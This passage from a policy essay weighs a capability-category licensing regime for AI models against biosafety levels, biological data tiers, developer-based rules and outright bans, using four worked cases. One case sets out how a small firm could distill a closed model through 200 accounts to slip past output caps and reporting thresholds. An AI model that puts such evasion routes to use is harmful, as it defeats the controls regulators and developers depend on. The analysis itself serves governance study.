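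The model's training is far too small to trigger the spending test or the site reports. If the laboratory used restricted, newly measured data on how mutations change a virus, it had to apply for the data, so the regulator knew about the project before training began. Examiners place the model in AI-3 because it helps specialists and does little for novices. After the review, the laboratory decides to keep the weights and let approved researchers use the model on its server. The regime works well in this case and costs little.

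But if the laboratory used data that were already public, no rule brings the model to anyone's attention. The laboratory can post the weights the same afternoon without breaking any rule it is likely to know about. The regime then depends on somebody testing the model after copies are already on other computers.

### A closed frontier model

A company that spends $3 billion a year plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations and expects it to produce an AI-2 model. The company has to protect the weights to SL3 before training starts, because partly trained versions are worth stealing too. Examiners test the model during training and again at the end. It breaks into a hardened test network in nine attempts out of ten, so the AI-2 license applies. The company sells a version with safeguards and gives vetted security teams the full version.

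In this case the licensing decision comes early enough to matter, because the developer holds every copy of the model. If customers find a way around the safeguards, the developer can fix the safeguards or the regulator can suspend the license.

If the review takes 30 days and open-weight models trail by three to seven months, it uses up between a seventh and a third of the time defenders have to prepare. Vetted defenders should therefore get access during the review.

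The regime's weak point is the company's forecast of a model's category because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a model's capabilities are hardest to establish while it is still training. If the company expects an AI-3 model and gets an AI-2 model, the weights will have only SL2 protection until someone notices.

### An open-weight model one step below the frontier

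Another company wants to publish a model that breaks into a weakly defended network in one in ten attempts, which puts it in AI-3. The company submits a comparison of the model with and without the security material it removed. Examiners try to restore the lost skills by fine-tuning, and the model stays in AI-3. After 90 days the company releases the weights. Four months later a third company trains the model much further, which moves it into AI-2.

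The decision was correct given the evidence, but it came too late to matter. A longer test would not have helped much, because Moonshot used more computing power to turn Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro than to train K3, and no examiner will use that much on each application. The regime could instead treat every open AI-3 model as the AI-2 model it may become, but that would bar nearly all strong open models, including those that help defenders check old code.

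The regime can still hold the third company to its own duties if that company operates within the regulator's jurisdiction. If it doesn't, the regulator can only forbid local sites from hosting the result.

The 90-day wait is similarly limited. It would roughly double the shortest lags between closed and open models, but only if the leading open developers followed it, and the best open-weight models in December 2026 were Chinese. Probably, American companies would wait, a Chinese model would overtake theirs, and the exception for equally capable free models would then release the American companies from the stricter rule.

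### A cheap model distilled from a closed one

A small company collects two million answers, averaging 1,000 tokens, from an AI-2 model. It uses them to train an open model with 30 billion weights, going through the data three times:

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10²¹ operations

That is a hundredth of the level at which a site would report the customer, and it costs about $2,000. The cap on exchanges would also do little, because someone with 200 accounts could collect the answers in 100 days.

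The regime's only good chance to intervene is while the company is collecting the answers. If the developer notices the false accounts, it can close them and warn other developers through the agency. A rule that any model distilled from an AI-2 model counts as AI-3 until tested would bind honest companies, but this company has no reason to disclose where its data came from.

If the developer sells the model as a service, examiners may buy access, test it and seek an emergency order. If the developer publishes the weights, examiners can only test the model and tell defenders what to expect, as the British and American institutes did with K3. They have less power than a port with radiation monitors, which can hold a suspect container.

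### How rival templates handle the same cases

Other templates would draw the lines elsewhere. The table applies each to the four cases.

| Template | Small biology model | Closed frontier model | Open-weight model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment levels, as in biosafety | Covers the laboratory, until the weights leave | Suits it well | Ends at release | Misses it |
| Tiers for biological data | Acts before training, if the data are new | Removes some knowledge of viruses | Removes some knowledge of viruses | Misses it |
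| Rules on large developers | Misses it | Suits it well | Covers it only if the developer is large | Misses it |
| Ban on the top category | Misses it | Stops it only above the line | Stops it only above the line | Misses it |

None of them catches the distilled model. They differ mainly in how early they act and how much they ask a regulator to know.

### Biosafety levels and pathogen rules

Biologists have long had to control things that multiply, and American laboratories do so at four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff work on an open bench with microbes that do not usually make healthy adults ill. At level 4, they handle viruses such as Ebola in sealed cabinets or while wearing suits with their own air supply. The level depends on the procedure as well as the organism. For example, laboratories could run routine COVID-19 tests at level 2 but needed level 3 to grow the virus.

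The template's best idea for AI is adjusting controls to how a system is used. A model that runs unattended for days with network access may need tighter control than the same model answering questions. Source regulators do this only roughly, by moving a type of use up or down a category.

However, biosafety levels mainly protect workers and neighbors from accidents and barely address theft or deliberate release. Bloomfield and colleagues also point out that US biosafety guidelines bind only institutions that accept National Institutes of Health grants. This leaves much private research under voluntary rules.

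Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels loosely on this system, and its experience is the best evidence about how levels work for AI. The levels at first described both models and safeguards, but in 2024 Anthropic limited them to safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define tests for the next level ahead of time, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In its 2026 rewrite, it gave up fixed lists of controls for future models, calling them "overly rigid".

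The same objection applies to the four categories above, because a model can be weak in biology and strong in hacking but gets only one label. Assigning duties by field would fit better but would lose the simplicity that makes categories useful. A biosafety level also describes a laboratory that engineers know how to build, whereas Anthropic promised protection at its upper levels that nobody had yet designed.

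Part of the failure came from developers' freedom to change their own commitments. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their safety promises, with no external rule to stop them. A level may fail simply because the developer that wrote it can rewrite it.

The US rules on dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, do deal with theft. Laboratories must register, the FBI vets everyone with access, and approvals last no more than three years. The government must authorize each transfer in advance, and laboratories must report losses immediately. The rules exempt small amounts of toxins, which do not reproduce, but not small amounts of viruses or bacteria, because a single vial can be grown into any number. Model weights can also be copied, so one copy of an AI-1 model deserves the same protection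 as a hundred.

The select agent rules also show how little an inventory can do. After the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, the FBI concluded that an Army scientist had grown the spores from a flask in his laboratory, though a National Academies panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where they came from. Nobody had noticed anything missing, because a few drops are enough to start a culture. Growing a pathogen still takes skill and equipment that copying a file does not.

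The rules exclude pathogens in their natural environment because regulators cannot license wild animals. Licensing is similarly impractical for open-weight models already in circulation.

### Tiers for biological data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, which grade data by how much it would help an AI model learn dangerous things about viruses.

| Level | Data | Who may use them |
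|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | Gene sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users with managed access, whose downloads the provider logs and limits |
| BDL-2 | How animal viruses jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users with accredited identities and hardware keys |
| BDL-3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist drugs | Users with approval for the specific purpose |
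| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Users who pass screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would bring their code to a secure computing environment and take out only results that someone had checked. An independent board would write the rules, and scientists would get guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. The general idea has support. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Science, 2026), by a related group, reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of such AI. *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026) compares the approach to the handling of sensitive health records.

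The argument for controlling data is that code and computing power are easy to get, while measuring how a mutation changes a virus takes a laboratory and money. A control on data also acts before any model exists. The restricted share is small, an estimated 1 percent of biological data according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with one of the proposal's authors. Of all the templates, this one is closest to controlling cobalt at the reactor where it is made.

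The scheme covers only new data, however, so everything already public stays public. The levels also assume that a model needs laboratory measurements to learn what makes a virus dangerous. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the scheme if that approach works broadly. The scheme would also be hard to extend to cyberattack, because models seem to learn much of the skill from ordinary programming, as Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro's training suggest.

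*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response* (2026), by a University of Virginia writer, raises the further objection that much of the early research on how mutations affected the virus's binding to human cells might have fallen into a restricted level. The proposal would lift restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, which answers most of this objection. The exemption would not help in the first weeks, before officials agree that there is a significant outbreak, or with earlier work on related viruses that researchers suddenly need. Researchers could still get those data, but more slowly, with a delay that depended on how well the board kept to its deadlines.

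### Rules on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of classifying models, with rules triggered, for example, by spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that training compute has become a poor guide to a model's capabilities. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Training compute is also hard to define, because a regulator has to decide whether to count failed runs or the computing that produced artificial training data.

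A rule on the company needs none of this. It also covers risks that do not come from any model, such as lax protection of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee. And it removes a bad incentive, since developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one triggers the law. The example regime has the same flaw, so outside examiners do the testing and spending alone is enough to bring a company under the regime.

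Companies might split up to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat firms under common control as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious.

They compare AI with banking and drugs. A failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. A drug mostly stays the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators approve the drug. By that reasoning, a closed model resembles a bank's product, because its developer keeps running and changing it. A published model resembles a drug that has left the factory, which is a reason to judge the model itself at release.

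The approach is weakest where copying matters most. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, rules on a few rich firms will miss them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they "do not have any very good answer" for regulating models behind the frontier. They suggest strengthening critical infrastructure, and doubt that limits on possessing models would work without close cooperation between countries. The rules would miss both the small biology model and the distilled one, since neither developer spends even a thousandth of the limit.

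### Prohibition

The example regime licenses AI-1 models for use under guard. Supporters of a ban would not license these models. The Future of Life Institute would prohibit systems above its top compute limits until countries agree to lift the cap. ControlAI wants to outlaw certain abilities in models of any size, including breaking out of a controlled environment and surpassing humans in general tasks.

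Their argument is considerably stronger because AI models can be copied. Licensing allows a small yearly chance of failure at each site, which is tolerable when a failure means losing one capsule. If one leaked copy of an AI-1 model could lead to a pandemic, and nobody can recall it, the acceptable number of copies may be zero. A ban also spares officials from judging safety arguments written by people who know far more than they do. The Future of Life Institute responds to the worry about falling behind other countries by arguing that an uncontrollable system threatens the country that builds it first, so any advantage would be brief. It also points out that governments have already banned human cloning and biological weapons.

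But a ban needs a boundary just as a license does, and setting one raises the same measurement problem. The institute published its limit of 10²⁷ training operations in February 2025. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, about 10²⁶ operations would be enough to reach the same ability by the middle of 2027, and the ban would no longer cover everything it was meant to. ControlAI's rule against AI systems that improve other AI systems avoids this problem, but it would prohibit research that leading companies already do every day. Enforcement would also have to be international, because a model trained in one country can reach the rest within hours.

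Source regulators have mostly allowed Category 1 material because cancer patients need it, but have pushed users toward substitutes where these exist, as many governments are doing with cesium chloride. The Future of Life Institute similarly argues that narrow AI tools, built for particular problems, could deliver almost all of the benefits companies expect from general systems. If that is right, a ban on the top category would forfeit few of those benefits. Nobody has tested the claim on the hardest uses, such as defending a network against an attacker who has an AI-1 model.
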